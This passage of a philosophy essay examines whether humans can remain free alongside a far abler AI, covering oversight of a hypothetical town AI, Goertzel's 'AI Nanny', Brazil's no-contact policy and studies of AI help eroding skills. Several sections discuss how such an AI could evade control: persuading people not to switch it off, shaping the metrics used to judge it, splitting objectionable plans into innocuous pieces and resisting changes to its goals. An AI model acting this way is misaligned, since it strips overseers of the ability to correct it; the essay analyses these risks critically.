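| Accountability | Independent central banks | Several checks fail together | Technical progress, at least in part |
| Openness to correction | Roman dictators | It must accept limits it could overcome | Technical progress, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | The European Commission | Its ability gives it uncontrolled power | New theory |
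| Limited scope | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Its mandate keeps growing | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one agent | Better institutions |

Rost argues that a formal power to override the AI isn't enough for non-domination if people lack the practical ability to use it. Legislators can change a central bank's mandate, and occasionally do, because they and their economists understand enough to see when they should. Reformers can usually deal with a dominating institution by replacing its officials or narrowing its powers, but if the domination comes from the gap in ability itself, it is unclear what they should reform.

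Suppose the town hall in Wexcombe has a working switch that turns the AI off. The residents might still be unable to use it. They might not notice that anything was wrong. They might notice but have no hospital except the one the AI runs. Or they might call a meeting about it, and the AI, knowing what wording would sway each of them, might talk them out of it.

Checks on the AI would also stop backing each other up. A secretive central bank can still have to answer to a parliamentary committee, which can press for a new governor. Rost says that checks on a much abler agent all depend on whether the overseers can judge its performance, so they weaken together. As a hypothetical example, if three independent checks each catch half of all bad decisions, one bad decision in eight gets past all three, but half would get through if the checks relied on the same overseers and missed the same decisions.

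A limited mandate would also tend to expand. Voters may hand over more work because the AI did the first task well, an emergency may lead the AI to exceed its powers, and the boundaries between tasks are vague. In Wexcombe, if the AI ran the hospital well, voters might let it decide what the school serves for lunch, and then what the market sells.

One could object that people don't need to understand an agent to judge it. Most patients can't follow a surgeon's reasoning, but they can find out how many of her patients survive. Rost regards judging an AI by its results as the most promising way to justify its authority, but sees two difficulties. The AI may change the world so much that no one can tell what would have happened without it, and it can influence the measures people use to judge it. These difficulties seem less serious in medicine than in running a whole economy, because survival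 is easy to count and Wexcombe could compare itself with another town.

Rost also considers whether the result is circular, since a ruler whom citizens can't understand will fail any criteria that assume they can. He answers that the same criteria produce mixed results for existing institutions, so they aren't rigged. This is only partly convincing, because humans staff all those institutions. His better answer is that the failures may expose gaps in political theory as well as faults in the arrangement. He leaves open what it could mean to contest the decisions of a far more capable agent.

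His proposals are tentative. Several AIs with different goals could check each other, so that people don't depend on just one. People could limit an AI's authority to areas where they can judge the outcomes, and independent reviewers could enforce the limits of its mandate. He also wants formal models of whether institutions can oversee an agent that no individual understands. He mentions experiments in which rules written through public deliberation guided AI systems about as well as rules written by experts. None of this solves the problem of non-domination, which he thinks still needs a new theory.

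### Parity or refusal

If freedom does require rough equality of ability, the right to refuse augmentation is in trouble:

1. People are free only if no one has uncontrolled power over them.
2. A far abler agent always has uncontrolled power over less able ones, whatever institutions they set up.
3. So people are free only if no far abler agent exists alongside them.
4. They can bring this about only by becoming about as able themselves, or by preventing or disabling the stronger agent.
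5. So people who want to be free must either augment themselves or get rid of the stronger agent.

Sparrow chooses prevention, and says that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously should reconsider AI research. Prevention doesn't alter anyone's brain, but it has drawbacks. Edda's hospital might be much worse without the AI. Prevention also has to happen early, because people can't rely on switching off an agent that can defeat any attempt to limit it. The argument also applies to augmented people. If augmentation could make people able enough to control everyone else, the unaugmented would have to stop their neighbours from going that far, which would restrict the neighbours' right to develop.

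If prevention fails, only augmentation is left. Ruth may still refuse an implant, but she would then give up her freedom as well as some customers. No one has threatened her, so by the baseline test no one has coerced her. She would still lose more by refusing than anybody should have to lose for keeping their brain as it is.

Augmentation might not make the weaker agent free. If an implant raises a person's ability from 100 to 150 while the AI's is 10,000 and growing, she has taken on the risks of augmentation and the AI still dominates her. If the AI designed the implant, she has also given it a new way to interfere with her. Perhaps only a merger so complete that no separate AI remained would create parity, and few people who value their independence would choose that.

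A republican also cannot use the argument to justify compulsory implants. If the AI operated on Edda to make her its equal, it would be using uncontrolled power over one of her most personal choices. She is entitled to prefer an unaugmented life under a superior to an augmented life without one, just as people may choose safety or friendship over independence. The argument makes refusing augmentation less attractive, but it does not justify overriding a refusal.

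The weakest step is the claim that institutions can never control a far abler agent. Equal ability has never been enough to prevent domination. Wives were as able as their husbands when the law gave husbands control of their property. Equal ability isn't necessary either, since a frail pensioner can deal with a heavyweight boxer without fear or deference if the police will come when she calls. The police and the courts have to be strong enough to restrain him, and they have to answer to her as much as to him. To be free together, unequal people need a shared power that is stronger than any of them and that even the weakest can help to control.

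The eyeball test concerns equal standing, which humans have despite large differences in strength, wealth and intelligence. So Sparrow is too quick to conclude that we couldn't have a relationship of equals with a superintelligence because we wouldn't be its equals.

Whether the same protection could work against an AI depends on how strong the AI is compared with everyone else combined, including other AIs. An AI that is much cleverer than any resident of Wexcombe might still be weaker than the national government and its AI systems. Dominating someone also takes means, which is why a brilliant prisoner doesn't dominate a dull guard. Much of the AI's power over Wexcombe comes from running the hospital, the school and the market together. If three separate systems ran them, each would have less to threaten anyone with, although they might cooperate against the residents.

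Economists have reached a similar point about welfare. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a huge difference in strength doesn't guarantee disaster for humans, and looks at cases where they can impose credible sanctions on a superintelligence or where it has rivals. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, however, Mohseni (2026) expects this kind of leverage to shrink as AI becomes more capable. Being well off isn't the same as being free, but people who have lost all leverage have also lost antipower.

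If an AI became stronger than every possible coalition against it, step 2 would be true, and no institution could make the residents fully free. Some checks would still be better for them than none, since domination has degrees. Not everyone would have to augment to provide those checks. A town might rely on a few augmented volunteers to understand its AI, as legislators rely on economists to understand a central bank. The other residents would have to be able to dismiss the volunteers, and might have trouble telling whether the volunteers had started to side with the AI.

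The AI could also give up some of its power, which a promise to behave well would leave intact. It could teach residents to run the hospital, keep the records in a form they can read, and stay out of any debate about whether to switch it off. Rost raises the possibility that a capable agent might accept limits because people's trust would help it do its job. Wexcombe could test whether the limits were real by turning the AI off for one weekend a year. After a few such weekends, the residents would know what they lose when they switch it off and which skills they still need to learn to reduce that loss.

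## Protection that stops growth

A weekend without the AI would show the people of Wexcombe which skills they lack, but not why they never learned them. A protector can stop people from growing by forbidding them to try things, as a machine proposed by one AI researcher would. It can also keep the rest of the world away from them, and Brazil practises something like this. Or it can do everything that matters before they get the chance, as in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels.

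### Prohibition: a nanny for humanity

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a machine that would hold back dangerous technology until people understood it better. He mainly wanted to delay the Singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can predict what follows. His argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology.
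2. As technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less money and intelligence.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor new technology and prevent disasters.
4. An AI Nanny would be much easier to build than a machine that could reliably bring about a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable.

He concludes that trying to build a Nanny is probably a good idea, though he finds the idea odious and says he would love to hear a better one.

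The Nanny would be roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge force of robots. Its goals would include helping to abolish disease, scarcity and involuntary death, and preventing any technology that threatened its ability to pursue its other goals. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, and from doing anything that most humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

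Goertzel's AI Nanny would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. He chose the name because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. The children then run their own lives, but here another machine would take over, so the plan could succeed completely without humans ever being in charge again.

The 200-year term also fits badly with the fifth premise. Goertzel says that if people worked out how to build a safe successor after 20 years, they would have to wait the other 180, and should be patient. If they hadn't worked it out by the end, they could launch the Nanny again, perhaps with a better condition for ending it. The abstract of his 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, mentions a version that would prevent the Singularity forever.

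When Althaus (2011) summarised the proposal on the forum LessWrong in *LINK*, several readers doubted that the Nanny would ever give way to the better AI. One pointed out that this AI would itself be a threatening technology, and that preparing it would take research and prototypes, which the Nanny is supposed to stop. Another, Richard Kennaway, observed that the right time to repeal temporary measures tends never to arrive. Britain's income tax, which Robert Peel brought back in 1842, still expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time. If a 200-year Nanny had an 80% chance of renewal at the end of each term, it would last five terms on average, or 1,000 years.

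The conflict between the Nanny's goals is the more serious problem. Suppose the AI in Wexcombe takes on the role. Tomas grows up, becomes an engineer and wants to build a system that can check the AI's forecasts. The system would have to be nearly as capable as the AI to be useful, so the AI forbids it. Tomas and everyone else may read about such systems but never build one. Because of this ban, the residents know hardly any more about building a safe one after thirty years than they did at the start, and the AI can truthfully report that they aren't ready.

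Carl Shulman, another reader, suggested that the ban would probably cover only unauthorised or unsupervised work. That would help, since Tomas could apply for a licence. But the Nanny would then decide how quickly the people it looks after could learn to do without it.

The rule about majority opposition offers less protection than it seems to. The reader who raised the problem of prototypes also noted that whether people object to a plan depends a good deal on how someone presents it. The Nanny could split an objectionable plan into harmless-looking pieces, or people might come to trust it so much that they stopped objecting to anything. Goertzel openly admits the risk of a mistake, but he replies only "Oops" when he imagines someone discovering a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

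Other critics doubt that a Nanny could be built in time to help. Chalmers argues in *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators on his earlier article, that a Nanny is harder to build than an unrestricted system of the same intelligence, so by the time one exists, somebody will probably have built an unrestricted system a level above it. He still thinks the idea deserves serious consideration. *Nanny AI*, a wiki entry, reports an argument by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, the fourth premise is false and building a Nanny first would gain no time.

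A ban doesn't have to freeze anyone's growth. If Wexcombe forbids people to culture smallpox at home, they can still learn almost everything else, including most of biology. Goertzel's ban is different because it covers whatever might threaten the Nanny. This could include augmentation, if it made people clever enough to outwit the Nanny, and the ban would then override their right to develop as well as stop dangerous machines.

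### Isolation: Brazil's no-contact policy

For much of the twentieth century, Brazil sent expeditions to find isolated indigenous peoples and "pacify" them. Superinteressante's *Por que o Brasil não faz contato com povos indígenas isolados?* describes how the men who led these expeditions came to oppose them. One leader, Sydney Possuelo, took part in first contact with seven peoples, and says that all seven lost language, culture, territory and autonomy, and that many members fell ill and died. They had no immunity to common infections, so influenza could kill them. Priscilla Oliveira, an anthropologist at the campaign group Survival International, says it was common for half of a people to die in the first year after contact, even when the expedition brought doctors and medicine.

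In 1987 Brazil's indigenous agency, Funai, stopped seeking contact with isolated peoples. But missionaries had reached the Zo'é people in the north of Pará during the 1980s, and a quarter of the Zo'é died of ordinary illnesses, according to Superinteressante's *Os últimos povos isolados*. The mission disputes the magazine's account.

Funai now tries to keep intruders out and to learn what it can from a distance. Superinteressante's *Arqueologia do presente* describes how the agency's trackers interpret the traces people leave in the forest. A hammock tied to an unusually strong stake suggests that a woman is pregnant, and a badly made basket may be the work of a child learning to weave. One tracker has followed the traces of the Hi-Merimã people for so long that children whose signs he recorded in 2010 are now adults. Sometimes the trackers find a path blocked with woven branches and straw,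 which means nobody should go further.

**The case for controlled contact.** Walker and Hill (2015) argued in *Protecting isolated tribes*, an editorial in *Science*, that governments should stop leaving isolated peoples alone. Loggers, miners and others already meet them sometimes and bring disease but no treatment. The editorial's abstract recommends controlled contact instead, with food and round-the-clock medical care. Truthout's *Uncontacted Tribes Don't Need the Protection of Western Anthropologists* quotes and attacks Walker and Hill's claim that a government violates its responsibilities if it refuses well-planned contact.

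Survival International (2015) called the editorial "dangerous and misleading". Walker and Hill had written that well-designed contact can be quite safe, but the group replied that Walker and Hill's own examples had been catastrophic and left many people dead. In *A Dangerous Controversy*, Survival International says that starting contact must be the isolated peoples' choice alone, and that the way to protect them is to secure their land. The same page lists statements against the proposal from indigenous organisations, Brazilian experts and the Guajajara, who share a territory in Maranhão with isolated groups of Awá.

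Both sides agree that past contact killed a great many people. They disagree about how much safer planned contact would be and how well the state can keep everyone else out. An example with invented figures shows why both matter. Suppose planned contact would kill 10% of an isolated group and unplanned contact would kill half. If the chance of unplanned contact is 3% each year, it is about 46% over twenty years. The group's expected loss over that time is then about 23%, so planned contact looks better. If guards cut the yearly chance to 1%, the expected loss falls to about 9%, and leaving the group alone looks slightly better. If planned contact also kills half, as Oliveira says happened even with doctors present, waiting is better at either rate.

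Figures like these show that a no-contact policy depends on guards to keep outsiders away. If a state keeps its own doctors out but lets loggers in, people face the risks of contact without medical help. The figures don't settle whether anyone may override a refusal.

**The policy in 2026.** Brazil still follows this policy, but with large gaps in protection. Funai has 114 records of isolated groups and has confirmed 29 of them. In O Povo's *Brasil lidera número de povos isolados, mas há lacunas na proteção* (2025), Fábio Ribeiro, who runs an observatory of isolated peoples, said that a group gets protection only once Funai can prove it exists. A Funai official replied that many unconfirmed groups already live inside protected areas. Mining applications surround 80% of the groups that Funai has confirmed or is studying. Funai confirmed in 1999 that the Kawahiva existed, but it began marking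 the boundaries of their land on the ground only in 2026, according to Brasil 247's *Funai inicia demarcação de terra Kawahiva após espera de quase 30 anos*.

On 16 November 2026, fifteen to twenty isolated Awá walked up to a Guajajara village in the Arariboia Indigenous Land and accepted yams. Superinteressante's *O que sabemos sobre o contato de indígenas awás isolados na Amazônia* reports that the two peoples couldn't understand each other's languages, and that the Awá returned to the forest and reappeared nearby the next morning. Some Guajajara thought the children and old people looked very thin, but nobody has confirmed malnutrition or established why the group came.

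Funai said it still does not seek contact and had activated a plan to limit the health risks, according to *Rare images of isolated Indigenous group in Brazil highlight threats* (2026). The minister for indigenous peoples, Eloy Terena, told officials not to force contact but also said the visit might be a cry for help. Funai added that a single meeting doesn't mean a group has given up its isolation, according to dnoticias.pt's *Brasil monta sala de crise após contacto de indígenas isolados* (2026).

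### Choosing isolation without knowing the alternative

According to Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?*, Walker and Hill assume that isolated people would eagerly accept contact if they had full information and knew that nobody was likely to enslave or massacre them. If Walker and Hill are right, the no-contact policy protects a choice that people make only because they are misinformed.

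Oliveira answers that these groups know about the society around them. They hear it, they see aeroplanes, and many descend from people who survived massacres. Two isolated Piripkura men in Mato Grosso know what outsiders are like because they have lived through decades of attacks by loggers and ranchers, and they want nothing to do with villages or cities.

But isolated people probably know much less about vaccines, antibiotics, or the laws now supposed to protect them than they do about the violence. They can't learn more without taking the main risk of contact, because visitors who could explain these things may bring diseases such as influenza. Ruth couldn't try out augmented life either, but she could at least read about it first.

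People need less information to refuse something than to consent to it. A householder can turn away a salesman without hearing what he sells, because she is only keeping what she already has. The same is true of a people that blocks a path with branches, at least while the threat they are responding to persists. Loggers and hunters still pose that threat around Arariboia. The argument from missing information would be much stronger if the forest were safe and a group stayed hidden only because it wrongly believed that an old danger remained.

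Children are a harder case. An Awá child didn't choose isolation, and Feinberg's trustee would want her to have more than one possible future. But contact would close off some futures too, and might kill her. She can also develop in the forest, where she learns to hunt, speak and weave baskets. Isolation would freeze her growth only if she could never leave. In February 2025 a man from an isolated group in Amazonas approached outsiders on his own initiative, according to Correio Braziliense's *Indígena isolado tenta contato voluntário no Amazonas* (2025), so leaving is possible, at least for an adult who can make the journey.

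If hunger drove the Awá to the village, however, they didn't end their isolation freely either. By the baseline test for coercion, people are entitled to a forest that illegal loggers haven't emptied. A protector that lets the forest shrink and then welcomes the people who leave it can't claim that those people chose contact.

### Pre-emption: the Culture and its Minds

In Banks's novels, the Culture is a civilisation with no money or shortages, whose people live in good health for about four hundred years. Vast artificial intelligences called Minds run its ships and cities, and hardly anything is forbidden. The one desire the Culture can't satisfy from its own resources is "the urge not to feel useless", so some of its citizens meddle in less advanced societies.

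In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky complains that the people in Iain M. Banks's Culture don't live by their own strength. Anyone who wants something asks a Mind, which provides it and never tells them to work it out for themselves. He also objects that they don't seem to get any cleverer in four hundred years, when he thinks they ought to grow into Minds themselves.

Yudkowsky's second complaint, which he considers more important, is that the Minds have taken over as the main characters. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats the White Witch while the four children who are supposed to be the heroes play little part. He asks whether readers would prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds. He imagines a critic objecting that nobody could remove the Minds and keep the rest, and replies that the Minds are then a necessary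 evil.

His argument allows for building superior minds, but he thinks that either such minds should stay out of the places where human-level people live, or the people there should have emotions that let them be overshadowed without suffering. He also says he would not create a sentient superintelligence on his own authority, because that would take the decision away from everyone else.

Many of his readers would welcome the Minds. One said that he wouldn't be the main character of history anyway and only wanted the story to go on. Another thought human societies need something like the Minds to stop people who seek power from wrecking them. A third observed that people can call a plumber to fix a broken tap without feeling that their lives have lost meaning. Others pointed out that people still play chess although computers beat them. They also recalled a composer in one of the novels who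 learns that a Mind could write symphonies as good as his. The Mind tells him that this takes nothing away from his achievement, and the novel compares composing to climbing a mountain when one could take a helicopter to the top.

These replies deal fairly well with the second complaint. Ruth was never going to be the most important person in the world, or even the best baker, and she can live with that. If being a main character means that nobody nearby is greater, most people have never been one. Yudkowsky's own remedy also has a problem, because keeping everyone's story their own would require somebody to hold back the people who grow fastest, much as Goertzel's Nanny would. When a reader asked what would happen once the first human grew into a Mind and overshadowed everyone else, Yudkowsky suggested fencing off people who grow too fast, or slowing their experience of time.

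The complaint about living by one's own strength is harder to answer, because some abilities can't be kept up as hobbies. Chess players can improve by playing each other without hurting anyone, but doctors have to learn by treating patients who need them. Suppose Tomas wants to be a doctor. He can read anything he likes, and the AI will answer his questions. But the AI misdiagnoses one patient in a hundred and a beginner would misdiagnose one in twenty, so every sensible patient asks for the AI. Tomas and the rest of his generation never treat anybody, even though nobody has forbidden them to practise medicine and no patient has wronged them.

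Whether that counts as frozen growth depends on who closed the path. If the residents understand what they are giving up and still want the AI to do all the medicine, they closed it themselves. The AI closed it if it could have safely kept some work open to learners, such as sprains and second opinions, but took everything because that was quicker. Several readers raised the same doubt about the Culture when they asked why its people don't simply become Minds. If they can and don't want to, nobody has frozen them, unless the Minds arranged for them not to want to. Experiments can test whether help also weakens the skills people already have.

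### Doing, allowing and withholding

Philosophers distinguish doing harm from allowing it. On Philippa Foot's account, people do harm if they start a harmful sequence of events or keep it going, and allow harm if they fail to stop one that is already under way. Most people think doing harm is worse. James Rachels challenged this view with two cases. In the first, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. In the second, Jones means to do the same, but finds his cousin already drowning and watches without helping. Rachels thought Jones behaved no better than Smith.

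Withholding help doesn't usually violate the right to develop, because that right only forbids closing off growth. If the AI knows a better way to make bread and says nothing, Ruth's capacity to develop is unchanged. If it removes the books on yeast from the library or tells her that no better method exists, it has interfered with her search.

Withholding help sometimes amounts to blocking development. This can happen when no one else can provide the help. If the AI has taught Tomas since he was five, and no one else in Wexcombe can teach algebra, then the AI decides that he won't learn it by leaving it out of his lessons. It can also happen when people have given something up because they relied on the help. The AI took over the hospital and the residents' doctors retired, so leaving without warning would be closer to injuring the residents than to declining to help them. If they had kept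 their own doctors, the AI would merely be declining to help when it stopped treating patients.

Brazil allows isolated people to go without medicine, but it also actively keeps out missionaries and anyone else who wants to bring them news of the world. This barrier is justified because the people behind it put up barriers of their own. If Funai had blocked every path against the wishes of the Awá, it would have frozen their growth, even if it never went near them.

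Withholding an answer can also help someone grow, as when a geometry teacher lets students find a proof themselves, but that doesn't justify allowing serious harm. Aslan left Narnia for a hundred years and let the White Witch impose an endless winter, which Yudkowsky calls "Kind of an awful thing to do". The Narnians didn't need a century of tyranny to develop. Suppose the AI knows how to cure a disease that kills ten residents a year, and the residents would find the cure themselves in thirty years. If it kept quiet, some residents would become excellent biochemists, but 300 people would die and lose any chance to develop. Since the AI could easily tell them, it is more like Jones, who watches a child drown in the bath when he could save him, than a stranger who can't swim. It should share the cure, and could explain how it works to anyone who wants to find the next one.

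### Telling a pause from a freeze

A parent who keeps a child away from the stove only pauses her learning to cook, unless the parent never lets her learn. Four tests help distinguish a pause from a permanent stop when the protector is a state or a machine.

| Test | AI Nanny | Brazil's no-contact policy | The Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have a stated end? | Yes, within 200 years, but renewable | No date; it lasts until the group seeks contact | No |
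| Can people reverse it? | Hardly, since the Nanny resists changes to its goals | Yes, though nobody can undo contact | Partly; people can leave, but would have to learn what the Minds did for them |
| Do people know what they are missing? | They might not know what the Nanny has blocked | They know of outsiders, but probably little about medicine | Mostly; the Minds answer questions, but also manipulate people |
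| Can the protected people end it? | No | Yes, by walking to a village or a post | Each person can leave, but nobody can remove the Minds |

The Nanny is the only one of the three with an end date, yet it is the closest to a freeze. Brazil's policy has no end date and leaves people poorly informed, but it is the closest to a pause because a group of hungry people could end it in an afternoon. So the protected people's power to end the protection matters most. Mill's exception for peoples he thought unready for liberty also failed this test, since the rulers decided when the ruled had improved enough.

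The other tests matter because people can have that power and still be unable to use it, as with the off switch in Wexcombe's town hall. They need to know what they are missing and have something to go to, so reversibility matters too. An isolated group can still make contact later, but contact may permanently destroy its way of life, which is a reason to wait whenever the group isn't in danger. A date is most useful for people who can't yet end the protection themselves. Tomas can't dismiss his teacher at fourteen, so somebody should decide in advance how old he must be to do so.

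It also matters whether the power belongs to a group or to each person in it. If most of Wexcombe votes to keep a ban on building new AI systems, Tomas is outvoted and loses his career. He should at least be able to move to another town and build them there, which he couldn't do under a Nanny that watched the whole world.

By these tests, the income tax is a poor comparison for a Nanny that never leaves. The tax has outlasted its purpose by well over a century, but an elected Parliament renews it each year and could let it lapse. A ban on dangerous research in Wexcombe could work the same way. The AI would publish what it had blocked and why, and the ban would expire every five years unless the residents voted to keep it. Even if they kept renewing it for a hundred years, it would still be a pause, provided that the AI stayed out of the campaign and could not stop Tomas from building his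 machine once they had voted to end the ban.

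## Help that leaves people less able

A protector's help can leave people less able even when they are free to end it. Suppose the AI in Wexcombe forbids nothing, hides nothing and would leave if the residents asked. Tomas could still finish school worse at geometry than if he had learned from a textbook, because the AI answered each question before he had struggled with it.

### Needing help without losing ability

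Dependency and loss of ability don't always go together. Edda depends on the hospital for her arthritis treatment, but she hasn't lost any skill by accepting it. She has forgotten a good deal about slating since she retired, but she no longer mends roofs, so this hasn't made her depend on anyone. The worrying case is when a person still needs something done but can no longer do it because somebody else always did it for her. Someone may also never gain the ability. If the AI always wrote Tomas's proofs, his ability would stay where it was, and comparing him with his earlier self would show no harm.

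The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay argued in *Love's Labor* (1999) that dependency is an ordinary part of human life. Everyone starts as a baby who would die without care, and many become frail before they die. Her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities, needs lifelong care. Kittay objects to theories of justice that picture society as an agreement among independent adults, because they leave out people like Sesha and their carers. On her view, the residents of Wexcombe don't lose any dignity by needing the AI.

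In *Dependent Rational Animals*, also from 1999, Alasdair MacIntyre argued that people become independent only by depending on others. An independent reasoner, in his sense, can stand back from her desires and judge her own reasons for acting. A small child mostly tries to please the adults who feed her. Good parents and teachers get her to ask instead what is worth doing, and even as an adult she needs friends who will tell her when she is fooling herself. MacIntyre's account suggests asking whether Tomas works at a proof to earn the AI's praise or because he wants to know why it holds. Kittay's account adds the caution that Sesha's claim to care doesn't depend on her becoming more independent.

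Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that we have special duties to our children, patients and friends because their interests are vulnerable to our actions and choices. Most people instead think we have these duties because we took them on. The AI never promised the residents anything, but it runs their only hospital, so on Goodin's view it owes them far more than a passing stranger does.

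Goodin also warned that a dependency invites exploitation when power is unequal, the weaker party needs something that only the stronger one can supply, and the stronger one may withhold it at will. His remedy was to remove at least one of these conditions, for instance by making welfare payments a legal entitlement that officials can't refuse to people they dislike.

With these accounts in mind, one can object to a dependency on any of four grounds:

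- The person has no exit, because she can't stop taking the help at a cost she could bear.
- She has no alternative supplier.
- She has no say in the terms.
- Her abilities decay in a way she would not endorse if she thought about it.

A person can have alternatives without having an exit, and vice versa. Ruth might be able to choose between three AI bookkeepers but be unable to run her shop without one. Or there might be only one, which she could drop at any time and go back to paper. A diabetic can't give up insulin because of her disease, and that makes a second supplier and a say in the price more important to her. Ruth's skills may also decay. She may be glad to forget the tax tables but sorry to find that she can't tell when a supplier is cheating her. Experiments are needed to find out whether help causes such decay.

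### Help that the helper withdraws

Teachers have a name for help that is meant to build ability. In *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (1976), Wood, Bruner and Ross described a tutor teaching children aged three to five to build a pyramid from wooden blocks, and compared her support to scaffolding. She let each child do as much as possible alone, tried words first and stepped in with her hands only when words failed. The University of Delaware's *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* lists six things such a tutor does. If Tomas had to prove that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, the AI could do them as follows:

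1. It gets him interested, perhaps by asking him to draw a triangle that breaks the rule.
2. It simplifies the task by drawing a line through the top corner, parallel to the base, so that he only has to compare angles.
3. It keeps him on the problem when he wanders off.
4. It points out the gap between his attempt and a full proof, such as a pair of angles that he assumed were equal.
5. It keeps frustration down by letting him guess without losing marks.
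6. It shows him a tidy version of the proof he has half made.

On the next problem, the AI doesn't draw the line. If he manages without it, the AI helps even less on the one after that. David Wood later turned this into a rule that teachers should give slightly more specific help after a failure and slightly less after a success. In a small experiment in 1978, he and two colleagues found that young children learned to build the pyramid best from a teacher who followed this rule.

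Hendrick points out in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that the 1976 paper was descriptive. It therefore isn't evidence that scaffolding works better than other teaching. Hendrick adds that educators later merged the paper with Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of problems a learner can solve with guidance but not yet alone.

Too little help can also fail. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a semester-long trial in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. Students told what to fix had about three times the odds of revising their work as those given only questions to reflect on, and students given a mixture of the two did best.

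### Practising with the answers at hand

How well people do with help is weak evidence of what they have learned, so the useful experiments test them again without the help. The best-known one took place at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) divided nearly 1,000 students into three groups for four 90-minute maths sessions. The control group practised with textbooks and notes. The second group used GPT Base, a plain chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran the same model but had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. Afterwards everyone worked without AI.

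| Group | Practice, compared with the control group | Exam without AI, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | No detectable difference |

Bastani and colleagues think the students used GPT Base as a crutch. GPT Base worked much like Crane, the helper that did Ruth's accounts for her. GPT Tutor avoided the harm and more than doubled practice scores, but it produced no detectable gain on the exam. The experiment can't show whether the hints or the teachers' input made the difference, and it covered only about 15% of one semester's curriculum at one school, as PsyPost reports.

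A newer model than GPT-4 had a similar effect in much less time. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, everyone worked through twelve fraction problems, and some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had each solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. The people who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% in the control group.

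Liu and colleagues' first experiment excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed weak people from the control group but kept those in the AI group who had passed the cutoff with the AI's help. The second experiment fixed this flaw by testing people beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the control group. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was small enough to be chance.

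The losses were concentrated among people who had asked for answers:

| How people in the second experiment used the AI | Share of the AI group | Problems solved alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |

People chose how to use the AI, so we can't conclude that asking for answers did the damage. Those who ignored it practised under much the same conditions as the control group and still scored 12 points higher, so they were probably keener or better at fractions to begin with. The same kind of difference may explain part of the low score in the top row. Only the overall gap of six points comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. Nobody earned more for a right answer, so some people may simply have lost patience when the sidebar disappeared.

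### Programmers and students who asked for explanations

Help can hold back adults learning a skill for work in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them all. Half had an assistant running GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. The assisted half then scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz taken without AI, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%. The assisted programmers were not significantly faster at the tasks on average, partly because some spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the assistant.

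Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assisted programmers into six groups.

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix the errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
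| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The groups had only two to seven people each, and people sorted themselves into them, so the comparison can only suggest a cause. The gap between people with and without AI was largest on debugging questions, probably because the people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. Debugging is also the skill a programmer most needs for catching an AI's mistakes.

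Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite overall effect. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Half were allowed to use AI and had a GPT-4o account open. On a test without AI straight afterwards, this group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Their unaided essays were also better.

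This contradicts any simple claim that AI help makes people less able. Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things, and only 9% mainly had it do the work. Those 9% handed in better essays on the first day, but a week later, without AI, they no longer had that advantage.

Incentives may explain some of the difference between the trials. Contractor and Reyes told students they would be tested, paid them by performance and gave both groups the same amount of time. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told programmers to finish as fast as they could. People who want to learn and have time may use an assistant to teach them, while people in a hurry may have it do the work for them. This explanation fits the Turkish students less well, since they presumably cared about their marks. No trial in Fan's review randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did themselves, so the idea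 that this is what matters remains a good guess.

### After weeks or years

Fan reports a trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied with or without an unrestricted chatbot. The chatbot users scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework marks rose but their closed-book exam marks fell. The students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those who took it up may have differed from the rest in other ways.

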